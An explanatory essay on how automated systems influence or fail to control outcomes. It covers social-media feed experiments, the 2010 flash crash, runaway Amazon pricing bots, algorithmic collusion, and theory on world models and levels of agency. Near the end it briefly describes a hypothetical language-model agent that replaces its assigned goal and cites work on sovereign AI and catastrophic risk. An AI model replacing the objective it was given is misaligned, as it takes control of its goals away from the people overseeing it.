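Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These sources then made up 36.2% of what people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. In a related experiment, researchers removed most reshared posts for three months. People then knew less about the news but were not significantly less polarised, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook* by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina.

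For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that rearranged volunteers' feeds on X as the page loaded, so they didn't need the platform's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, and added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

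Stray and colleagues used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. They tried five alternative rankings, some chosen through a competition among researchers. One moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from sources across the political spectrum.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023 and published the study in *Nature*. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

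In the table, a standard deviation (s.d.) measures how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place, counting from the lowest, and a rise of 0.027 s.d. to about 51st.

| Experiment | People, including controls | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | no measurable effect |
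| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down | 727 | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts added | 529 | 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | policy and news views 0.12 s.d. more conservative; no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | no significant effect |
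| Stray and colleagues: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | polarisation down 0.027 s.d.; gap between the parties' ratings 1.5 degrees smaller |

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre España, considers even two degrees out of 100 meaningful because it roughly equals three years of natural change. The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. Stray and colleagues' estimate also depends on people who kept answering surveys. They received 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last, but found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

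### Why the results differ

Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their study could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues later found a larger effect, so sample size doesn't explain why the earlier study found none.

A better explanation is that the experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues ranked everything from like-minded sources lower, including holiday photos, and uncivil content only fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts specifically and cut people's exposure to them by 91%. Political posts also made up 32% of their volunteers' feeds, compared with 6.9% for the median Facebook user in 2020, partly because the researchers had screened out people who saw hardly any political posts.

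A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, according to CSMaP. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) reports that it also showed users more political content and more posts from moderate friends.

A study's results also depend on which attitudes it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or polarisation from switching the algorithm on, but they did find an effect on views about current issues, which people may change more easily than their party. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch.

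The most useful finding is that switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect to switching it on. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative political activists, and some people began to follow those activists, so they would still see the activists' posts in a chronological feed. This may also explain the results of the 2020 Meta experiments, since most participants had used an algorithmic feed for years. Nyhan and colleagues had warned that reducing like-minded content might have less effect than increasing it.

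Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment react differently from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

Finally, the experiments covered different platforms and years. "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok," Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker wrote in a commentary quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. All the experiments took place in the United States, most of them around a presidential election.

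### Moving an average and choosing an outcome

The experiments show that a feed's ranking can influence people's attitudes. Control in Dennett's sense would also require bringing people to a chosen opinion wherever they started, as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature.

No feed in these experiments controlled people's views. After seven weeks of X's algorithm, about three-quarters of the people who had switched to it still did not call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. People's final views depended largely on the views they started with. Democrats hardly changed theirs, and most of the effect came from Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages.

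People also counteracted the ranking. When Nyhan and colleagues showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources, users reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they saw and a smaller share of the posts from the other side, even though they saw more of the latter.

Stray and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to produce an intended effect. They added news to people's feeds mainly to improve their knowledge of the news, but that knowledge didn't improve significantly. The added news did reduce polarisation, by 0.044 standard deviations, and people reported worse experiences on the platforms. Across all five rankings, people felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own.

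A ranking program does control what people *see*. A browser extension could remove 90% of the hostile posts from hundreds of feeds in a week, whatever X's algorithm had put there.

The platforms' programs may not even be very good at maximising the one thing they are supposed to. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings increased the time people spent on X by an average of 0.32 minutes a day, which should not have happened if X's own ranking already kept them there for as long as possible. The alternatives reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit, however, and X may have been aiming at something other than time.

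### Could small effects decide an election?

A feed can change who wins an election without controlling individual voters. Suppose ten million people vote, half of them use the same feed, and its ranking makes one in a hundred of these users switch from candidate A to candidate B. Each of these 50,000 switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap between the candidates changes by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point, which is more than the winning margin in several national elections.

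The experiments can't rule out an effect of this size. When planning their study, Nyhan and colleagues calculated that with about 24,000 people they could detect a change in vote choice of 1.6 percentage points among likely voters, so they could easily have missed a change of one point. Other reassuring results have the same problem. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that removed political adverts from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks. It found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates, but an effect too small to detect in a sample of this size could still matter in a very close election.

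An experiment on individual users may also underestimate what a platform could do. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of a few thousand people on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, politicians and journalists would probably start writing the kind of post the new ranking favoured, and users would share different posts with their friends.

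Still, a ranking can decide an election without controlling the outcome. A ranking that shifts the margin by one point towards B will elect B if B would otherwise have lost by half a point, but not if B would have lost by five. A thermostat has the same kind of limit when its heater is too weak for a hard frost. Whoever sets the ranking usually can't tell in advance whether an election will be close enough, and the other side has its own ways of winning votes. By Chin and colleagues' definition, this is influence. But if the person setting the ranking always favoured the same side, that side would win more of the close elections over the years, and the losing candidates would have good reason to object.

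### The owner who sets the weights

The ranking program has no goal that concerns elections, but its owner might. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the owner would be the entity and the program would be part of the system. To steer opinion, the owner would also need to measure it, since clicks don't show whom people will vote for. That is not difficult. Piccardi and colleagues put short surveys in people's feeds and got answers while the experiment was still running. An owner could do the same, adjust the weights in response and survey people again, creating a feedback loop.

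An owner who wanted to favour one side might not have to give up much advertising revenue to do it. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the average change in time spent on each platform was less than half a minute a day.

Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects they measured depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. But their evidence doesn't establish that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in 2022, made its feed more conservative. They cite an earlier study that found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. They also ran their experiment about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. Conservative posts may have risen in the feed simply because they got more reactions. To find out whether an owner has steered a feed, investigators would need to know who changed the weights, when, and why, and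 they can't learn that from an experiment on users.

A platform's owner has the authority to decide how it orders posts, within the law, but nobody has given the owner the right to choose users' politics. As long as the company keeps its ranking weights secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether it is just ordering posts or trying to shape users' politics. The effects are also hard to monitor, because a platform can change its algorithm at any time, even during an experiment, without telling the researchers.

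The limits that the experiments found still apply to the owner. Full control of the weights lets the owner choose what appears at the top of millions of screens, but readers' opinions also depend on their friends, television, the news and what they already believed. The owner may be in control of the feed, and of a goal such as "fewer people see this story", without being in control of what people think.

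Users can also override the algorithm by leaving the platform or, as on X in 2023, switching to the chronological feed. About a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were already using that feed when the experiment began. But switching doesn't undo what the algorithm has already done. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed followed different accounts afterwards. If they had switched back, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. To restore their old feeds, they would have had to remember which accounts the algorithm had led them to and unfollow each one.

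## The 2010 flash crash: many trading programs and nobody in control

No single owner can control share prices the way a social media company can change its feed's ranking weights. Prices result from the orders of thousands of investors and firms, many of which leave the trading to programs. In the *flash crash* on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The programs at the centre of it did what their owners had set them to do.

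### Twenty minutes of trading

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The fall began in the *E-mini*, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the index falls.

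At 2:32 pm a fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to guard against losses on shares it already owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but the New York Times reported that officials had identified it as Waddell & Reed. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, and the money on offer to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

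Waddell & Reed used a selling program from Barclays Capital and set it to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

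Some of the buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold many contracts for long.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
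| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

Many individual shares reached their lowest prices after 2:45, when the E-mini was already recovering. Some changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. These prices came from *stub quotes*. Certain firms had to quote a buying and a selling price at all times, and a firm that didn't want to trade could meet this requirement by quoting absurd prices. Once the serious buyers had left, an order to sell at any price could be matched with a stub quote to buy at one cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

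### How working rules produced a crash

On the regulators' account, the programs affected one another roughly as follows. The volumes in steps 1 and 3 are invented.

1. The fund company's program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next.
2. High-frequency traders' programs buy some of these contracts. They keep their holdings small, so they soon sell the contracts on, often to one another.
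3. Each resale adds to the volume. If volume rises to 60,000 contracts a minute, the fund company's program sells 5,400, although no new investor wants to keep them.
4. There are now more contracts for sale than lasting buyers, so the price falls. The fund company's program takes no account of price and carries on.
5. The rapid fall triggers safety limits at other firms, and their programs stop trading. This leaves fewer buyers, so further sales push prices down more.

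The five steps are an example of *positive feedback*, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. A thermostat uses negative feedback, since a cold room turns on the heater, which warms the room. No engineer designed the trading loop. It ran through the programs of several firms, so a firm that tested only its own program would not have found it.

Markets normally have negative feedback too, because a falling price attracts people looking for a bargain. On 6 May this failed for a few minutes. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, gives the example of Procter & Gamble. Its shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Buyers with about $25 million between them could have stopped that last drop and would have made a large profit, since the price rose by more than 25% in the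 next five minutes.

When SEC staff asked trading firms why they had held back, the firms said they couldn't tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was faulty. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data was right.

### What caused it?

Not everyone accepts that the fund company's order set off the crash. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while the price was rising quickly. So heavy selling by this program was not enough by itself to make the price fall.

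Berman replies that the order caused damage by changing how other traders behaved, which took a few minutes. The state of the market also mattered. That morning there were standing offers to buy about 100,000 E-minis, but by 2:40 there were 15,000, and a few minutes later about 1,000. This seems to be the better explanation, particularly since the company's earlier sale of the same size had not caused a crash.

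High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold all day but held little, and called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price. While prices were crashing, this relationship did not differ significantly from that of the previous three days, but the slower intermediaries changed their behaviour.

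The high-frequency traders' combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts on all four days, so they were not going to absorb an order for 75,000. The price could fall without their programs malfunctioning, though the programs' normal behaviour included selling about 2,000 contracts as the market fell. Berman likewise says that these firms followed the market down, and he rejects both popular views, that they caused the crash and that they stabilise prices.

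Kirilenko and colleagues also list rival accounts. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. Another group found signs that trading was already abnormal hours before the crash. US authorities later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. These accounts differ on whose trading moved the price, but in all of them, nobody chose the path it took.

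### Two booksellers and one multiplication

A much simpler case involved only two programs. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports that in April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a reference work on fruit flies. Each seller used a program that set its price based on the other's.

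Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains the two rules. A seller called profnath charged 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook, so that it was always slightly cheaper. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered the book, so it needed a margin.

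Each program changed its price once a day. After both had done so, bordeebook's price had gone up by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

or nearly 27%. After *n* days, it was 1.2684<sup>*n*</sup> times the starting price. Eisen didn't see the beginning, but from a starting price of $100 it would have gone like this:

| Day | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,623 |
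| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

The price grows without limit because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been about 0.99, and both prices would have drifted down towards zero. Both rules can hold at once only if both prices are zero. You can't tell from one rule alone which way prices will go, since either rule is harmless against a rival with a fixed price.

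The price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, on 18 April. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, somebody at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program automatically followed with $134.97. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the spiral.

### Who was in control of what?

Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to who has it and at what level. In the bookseller example, profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than bordeebook, bordeebook wanted a margin of 27%, and each got what it wanted every day. Both presumably also wanted to sell the book, but they had no chance of doing so at $23 million. Each seller controlled a lower-level goal and, by pursuing it, lost control of the goal it was supposed to serve.

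Nobody was in control of the price during the flash crash, though some participants controlled other things. The fund company sold the 75,000 contracts it wanted to sell, but it had given its program no instructions to get a good price. The high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as they intended. The exchange could stop E-mini trading for everyone, and its automatic pause worked as designed.

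Nobody controls market prices on an ordinary day either, and a market in which one firm could set them would be worse. The failure on 6 May was that people lost control over whether their own goals were met, not that the market had no controller. Many small investors had placed *stop-loss orders*, which tell a broker to sell a share if its price falls below a certain level. These orders are meant to limit losses, but that afternoon some of them sold shares for next to nothing. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but not those in which shares had sold for half price.

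People could override their own programs. Many trading firms' programs paused automatically, and staff then decided whether to resume trading. Some switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the shares. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it took buyers out of the market when sellers most needed them. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the crowd is standing, half is sitting, and many people can't see the field.

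### Pausing everyone at once

The exchange's pause avoided this problem because it applied to every E-mini trader at the same moment. When a chain of automatic orders is about to move the price too far, the CME's system stops all trades for five seconds. For the E-mini, the limit was 6 index points, or a little over half a per cent. During the pause, traders can still place, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

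The CME's chief executive said the pause had given the market a chance to find buyers, according to Euromoney's *FX news*. He had an interest in saying so, but the price did start to rise immediately afterwards. We can't tell from a single case how far it would have fallen without the pause. The pause covered only the E-mini, and hundreds of shares on other exchanges kept falling.

Within months, the SEC approved *circuit breakers* for individual shares, which paused trading in a share on all exchanges if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rule first covered S&P 500 companies, then about a thousand companies and some funds. By October 2010 it had paused trading in about a dozen shares. Berman also reported wide support for *limit-up/limit-down*, which forbids trades outside a moving band of prices and so makes stub quotes useless. He said it treated the symptom but not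 necessarily the cause.

In late May 2010 the SEC had also proposed a single record of every order. Its staff then needed three months to assemble the data on shares, and Berman said such a record would have let them finish months earlier. The SEC approved both the price bands and the record in 2012.

Neither rule stops programs from reacting to one another, and they now do so more often. The CFTC (2019) found that the share of futures trades with an automated system on both sides grew over six years, while trades between two manual traders declined. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar sudden swing in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest such events may be part of a "new normal".

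### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can also settle at a price that is only somewhat too high, which is harder to notice than a crash or a $23 million book. This is called *algorithmic collusion* when nobody has told the programs to cooperate.

Suppose two shops buy the same kettle for $20 and sell it for $30. A hundred customers a day choose the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, so each shop makes 50 × $10 = $500. If one shop cuts its price to $29 and the other doesn't react, the first shop gets all the customers and makes 100 × $9 = $900. The other shop then has to cut its price as well, and competition drives the price towards $20.

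Suppose that each shop has a program that matches the other's price within a minute. A cut to $29 brings in hardly any extra customers, and the shop makes 50 × $9 = $450, which is less than before. If it raises the price to $31, the other program matches that too, and the shop makes $550. A program that tries small changes and keeps whatever raises the day's profit will therefore keep raising the price until another increase would drive away enough customers to reduce profit. The owners only told their programs to match prices and make money. They may never have spoken to each other, and laws against price-fixing mostly target rivals who have coordinated in some way.

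The result depends on how long the program waits before it counts its profit. A price cut looks like a success in the first minute, before the other shop reacts, just as cooking posts scored best when the feed counted only one day's clicks. New competitors and secret discounts can also bring prices down, so the example shows that collusion without an agreement is possible, but not how common it is.

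Profnath, one of the booksellers, had a reason to step in once somebody noticed the price, because nobody would buy the book. The kettle shops, by contrast, are making more money than before, so neither has a reason to override its program. Their customers would want to override the programs but can't.

### Mixing operators with and without AI

The companies that run a power grid also have to react to one another. RAND, a US research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and gradually increased the number of operators that used AI. The researchers wrote that the grid "performs well" "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold". After that, its overall performance began to decline.

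The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions. The other operators often didn't expect these actions, struggled to understand them, and had trouble responding as the grid's performance began to swing. Ashby's law of requisite variety helps to explain this. An operator that gains new actions can handle more disturbances, but those actions are new disturbances for its neighbours. If the neighbours' range of responses stays the same, they may no longer be able to handle them.

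If this explanation is right, the instability comes from mixing operators that have AI with operators that don't. It might ease once every operator had AI, or it might get worse as they all surprised one another. The result also depends on how the researchers modelled the operators, and it is not evidence that AI has made a real grid less stable.

In a separate study, RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings cut average electricity costs by about 10% and more than doubled energy reserves. Both findings can be true, because a program can help when studied by itself and still cause problems when it runs alongside others. RAND recommends that regulators set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. A sandbox with only one company's AI would probably not reveal the problem seen in the simulations,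 so regulators would have to test several operators together, some with AI and some without.

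## What a general agent has that a narrow optimiser lacks

Each trading program in the flash crash had one fixed task, as do the programs that run cooling plants and rank posts. A general agent has many. A proof shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that is competent at enough different goals must have learned how its surroundings work, and not just a separate habit for each goal.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether an intelligent agent needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, as a thermostat does, without any internal picture of its surroundings. Engineers later trained robots and game-playing programs that handled many tasks without a built-in model, which seemed to support Brooks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025)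 argue in *General agents contain world models* that such programs must have learned a model anyway if they are general enough. They define a *world model* as estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome in each situation.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent's environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out environments where something can break permanently. It sees the whole state and always responds the same way to the same history and goal.

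The simplest goal is to reach some state, immediately or eventually. Richens and colleagues build harder goals by combining simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent on any goal up to depth *n*. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires only this competence, so it applies regardless of the agent's training or internal structure.

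### The error bound

Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a certain outcome, and let *P̂* be an estimate that somebody works out from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth above 1 there is a way to get an estimate with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

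Deeper goals and fewer failures both tighten the bound, and one can make up for the other. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, has the same bound as a perfect agent if its goals are about ten times as deep. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it keeps up this level of success on very long tasks.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001 and a perfect agent can handle goals of depth 201, the bound is about 0.003, or about three times the probability. The agent could treat this outcome as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. This matters because many serious accidents are rare events.

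### Recovering a 70% chance from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in lifting a plastic cup 70% of the time. An observer wants to find out this success rate but can't look inside the robot or watch it lift anything. The observer can only give the robot goals and see what it does first.

The observer offers the robot a choice between two goals, each involving ten attempts to lift the cup. The robot chooses "at most *k* successes" by lifting first, or "more than *k* successes" by waiting first. This opening move doesn't count as one of the ten attempts. The robot can't drop the cup on purpose, because "lift" is a single action with fixed odds, so the best it can do is choose the more likely goal.

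| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | wait |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | wait |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | lift |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | lift |

The observer raises *k* one step at a time until the robot changes its opening move, which happens at 7. Richens and colleagues' procedure subtracts a half from this value and divides by the number of attempts, so the estimate is 6.5 ÷ 10 = 65%. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt has two sub-goals (lifting from the right position and getting the right result) and the opening move adds one more. For a perfect agent, the theorem's error bound at this depth is 14.5 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the robot changes its opening move at 70, the estimate is 69.5%, and the bound falls to 4.6 points.

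A robot with δ = 0.2 must still switch at 7. If it chose the less likely goal at *k* = 6, it would succeed at most 35% of the time, but it needs to succeed at least 52% of the time (80% of 65%). With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 55%, 65% or 75%. By repeating the procedure for every action and outcome, the observer gets a complete model of the robot's environment.

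Richens and colleagues also describe a simpler version. The observer asks the robot to choose between ten successes in a row and *k* failures in a row. Ten successes have a probability of 2.8%, two failures 9%, and three failures 2.7%, so the robot starts to prefer the successes when *k* reaches 3. From this the observer can estimate the chance of success on a single attempt at about 72%.

They tested this version on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. At a goal depth of 50, the average error of the recovered model was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, these agents planned with a model that their designers had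 built in. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. The claim that an agent without a built-in model must acquire one depends on the proof.

### Why an agent that looks one step ahead escapes

Suppose the observer asks the robot only to be holding the cup after its next action. The robot needs to know that lifting is more likely to achieve this than waiting. It would lift whether the chance of success was 70% or 7%, so its choice doesn't reveal which is true.

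Richens and colleagues prove that this holds for any agent that cares only about the next step. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same chance of leading to a given outcome. Every choice is then equally good, whatever that chance is, so nobody can learn it from the agent's choices. Longer goals are different because the robot has to compare totals, and whether seven successes in ten attempts is a lot depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

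The proof shows that a short-sighted system doesn't need a model, but it may still have one. A feed optimised only for today's clicks can predict very well what people will click on, but it doesn't need to predict how today's posts will affect next month's clicks.

### Other programs have models too

A chess program's internal board is a model of chess, and usually a perfect one because programmers wrote the rules into it. The cooling AI's neural networks are a model too. The theorem shows that competence at many goals requires a model, but not that having a model makes a program general. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose.

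A general agent differs from a narrow optimiser in the breadth of goals it can pursue. With a new way of scoring positions, a chess program could use its internal board to lose as quickly as possible or to get a knight into a corner. In Richens and colleagues' terms, it could be a general agent within the world of chess. It couldn't book a flight, because its model contains only pieces and squares. A general agent's model has to cover the domains in which people want things done, and once it has that model, each further goal requires much less new learning.

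In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which seems to imply that even a thermostat needs a model. Richens and colleagues object that under Conant and Ashby's assumptions, this means only that the regulator always gives the same response to the same state. A device that gives one response to every state would then also count as a model, although nobody could predict anything from it.

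Assuming that the agent sees everything is a serious limit, since no agent outside a game or simulation can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. It also requires less generality. In the robot example, the two goals together cover 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, whereas the new proof needs only goals made up of two different sub-goals.

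An agent that can pursue many goals may still be unable to cope when the world changes. The theorem assumes that the odds never change, so an agent could meet its conditions and still behave like the thermostat with the rewired heater. According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) covers agents that adapt to such changes, which need to know more, including which variables cause which.

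The theorem also doesn't establish whose goals the agent pursues. In the proof, the agent receives its goal as an input, like the history of past states, and never chooses one. An agent could satisfy every condition and still do nothing until instructed. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it would be a very capable system that somebody else uses, not an entity with goals of its own. The proof also doesn't show that the agent plans with its model, only that its behaviour contains the model's information.

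### Three pillars, and three other properties

Several authors have tried to grade the difference between a narrow program and a general agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three *pillars of agency*, each a matter of degree: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), goal-directedness, and *affordances* (the actions open to a system). Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because they can't act on the world.

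A system is goal-directed only if it prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to report accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers count mistakes about one class twice as heavily. Similarly, the social media feed's predictions of who will like or share a post favour no result, but the weights the company chooses add a preference.

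Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs all three pillars. Engineers can therefore make a system safer by restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting its actions, or letting it plan only over short periods. The cooling AI is quite strongly goal-directed, but it knows little beyond the plant and can change only a few settings.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad and adaptable scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). It defines full artificial general intelligence as having all three at or above the level of the best humans. For example, a superhuman Go program is very intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that waits for a person to approve every step is general but not autonomous.

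Aguirre argues that the more general a system is, the harder its behaviour is to foresee. A top chess program makes moves its programmers couldn't have predicted, but it only plays chess. The programmers of a general-purpose system may also fail to foresee what kinds of thing it will do, which makes it harder to write limits for it. Luo and colleagues' engineers had trouble writing limits even for a cooling plant.

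The two lists only partly overlap. Bengio and colleagues have no separate pillar for generality, which would fall partly under intelligence and partly under affordances. Aguirre's three properties don't include goal-directedness. He treats goals separately, on a scale from *obedient* systems, which do what their users want, to *sovereign* ones, which mainly follow their own goals. This scale bears more directly on who is in control. Aguirre expects autonomy and sovereignty to go together, and considers an obedient autonomous agent a concept "in tension", though he doesn't rule it out.

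### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, look at what a system can change about itself while it is running. They call this "runtime decision authority", meaning a technical ability, not a recognised right. They distinguish it from autonomy, by which they mean running without outside help. An ordinary thermostat is fully autonomous in this sense but has no agency, because it cannot change its own rule.

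Their scale has five levels, and each includes the abilities of those below it. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the systems discussed here.

| Level | What the system can change while running | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing: it follows a fixed rule | an ordinary thermostat |
| 2 | its own parameters and memory | a cooling controller that learns from new data |
| 3 | which ready-made tool or strategy it uses | a language-model agent that chooses between a search engine and a calculator |
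| 4 | how its parts work together | a language-model agent that splits up a task and decides which program does what |
| 5 | its objective | a language-model agent that replaces the goal it started with |

A *language-model agent* is a program that uses a model trained on text to choose its next action, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. These agents belong on different levels. Eslami and Yu put reasoning and memory at level 2, using tools at level 3, organising workflows at level 4 and re-planning goals at level 5. The same language model could therefore be at level 3 in one company's product and level 4 in another's, depending on the software around it.

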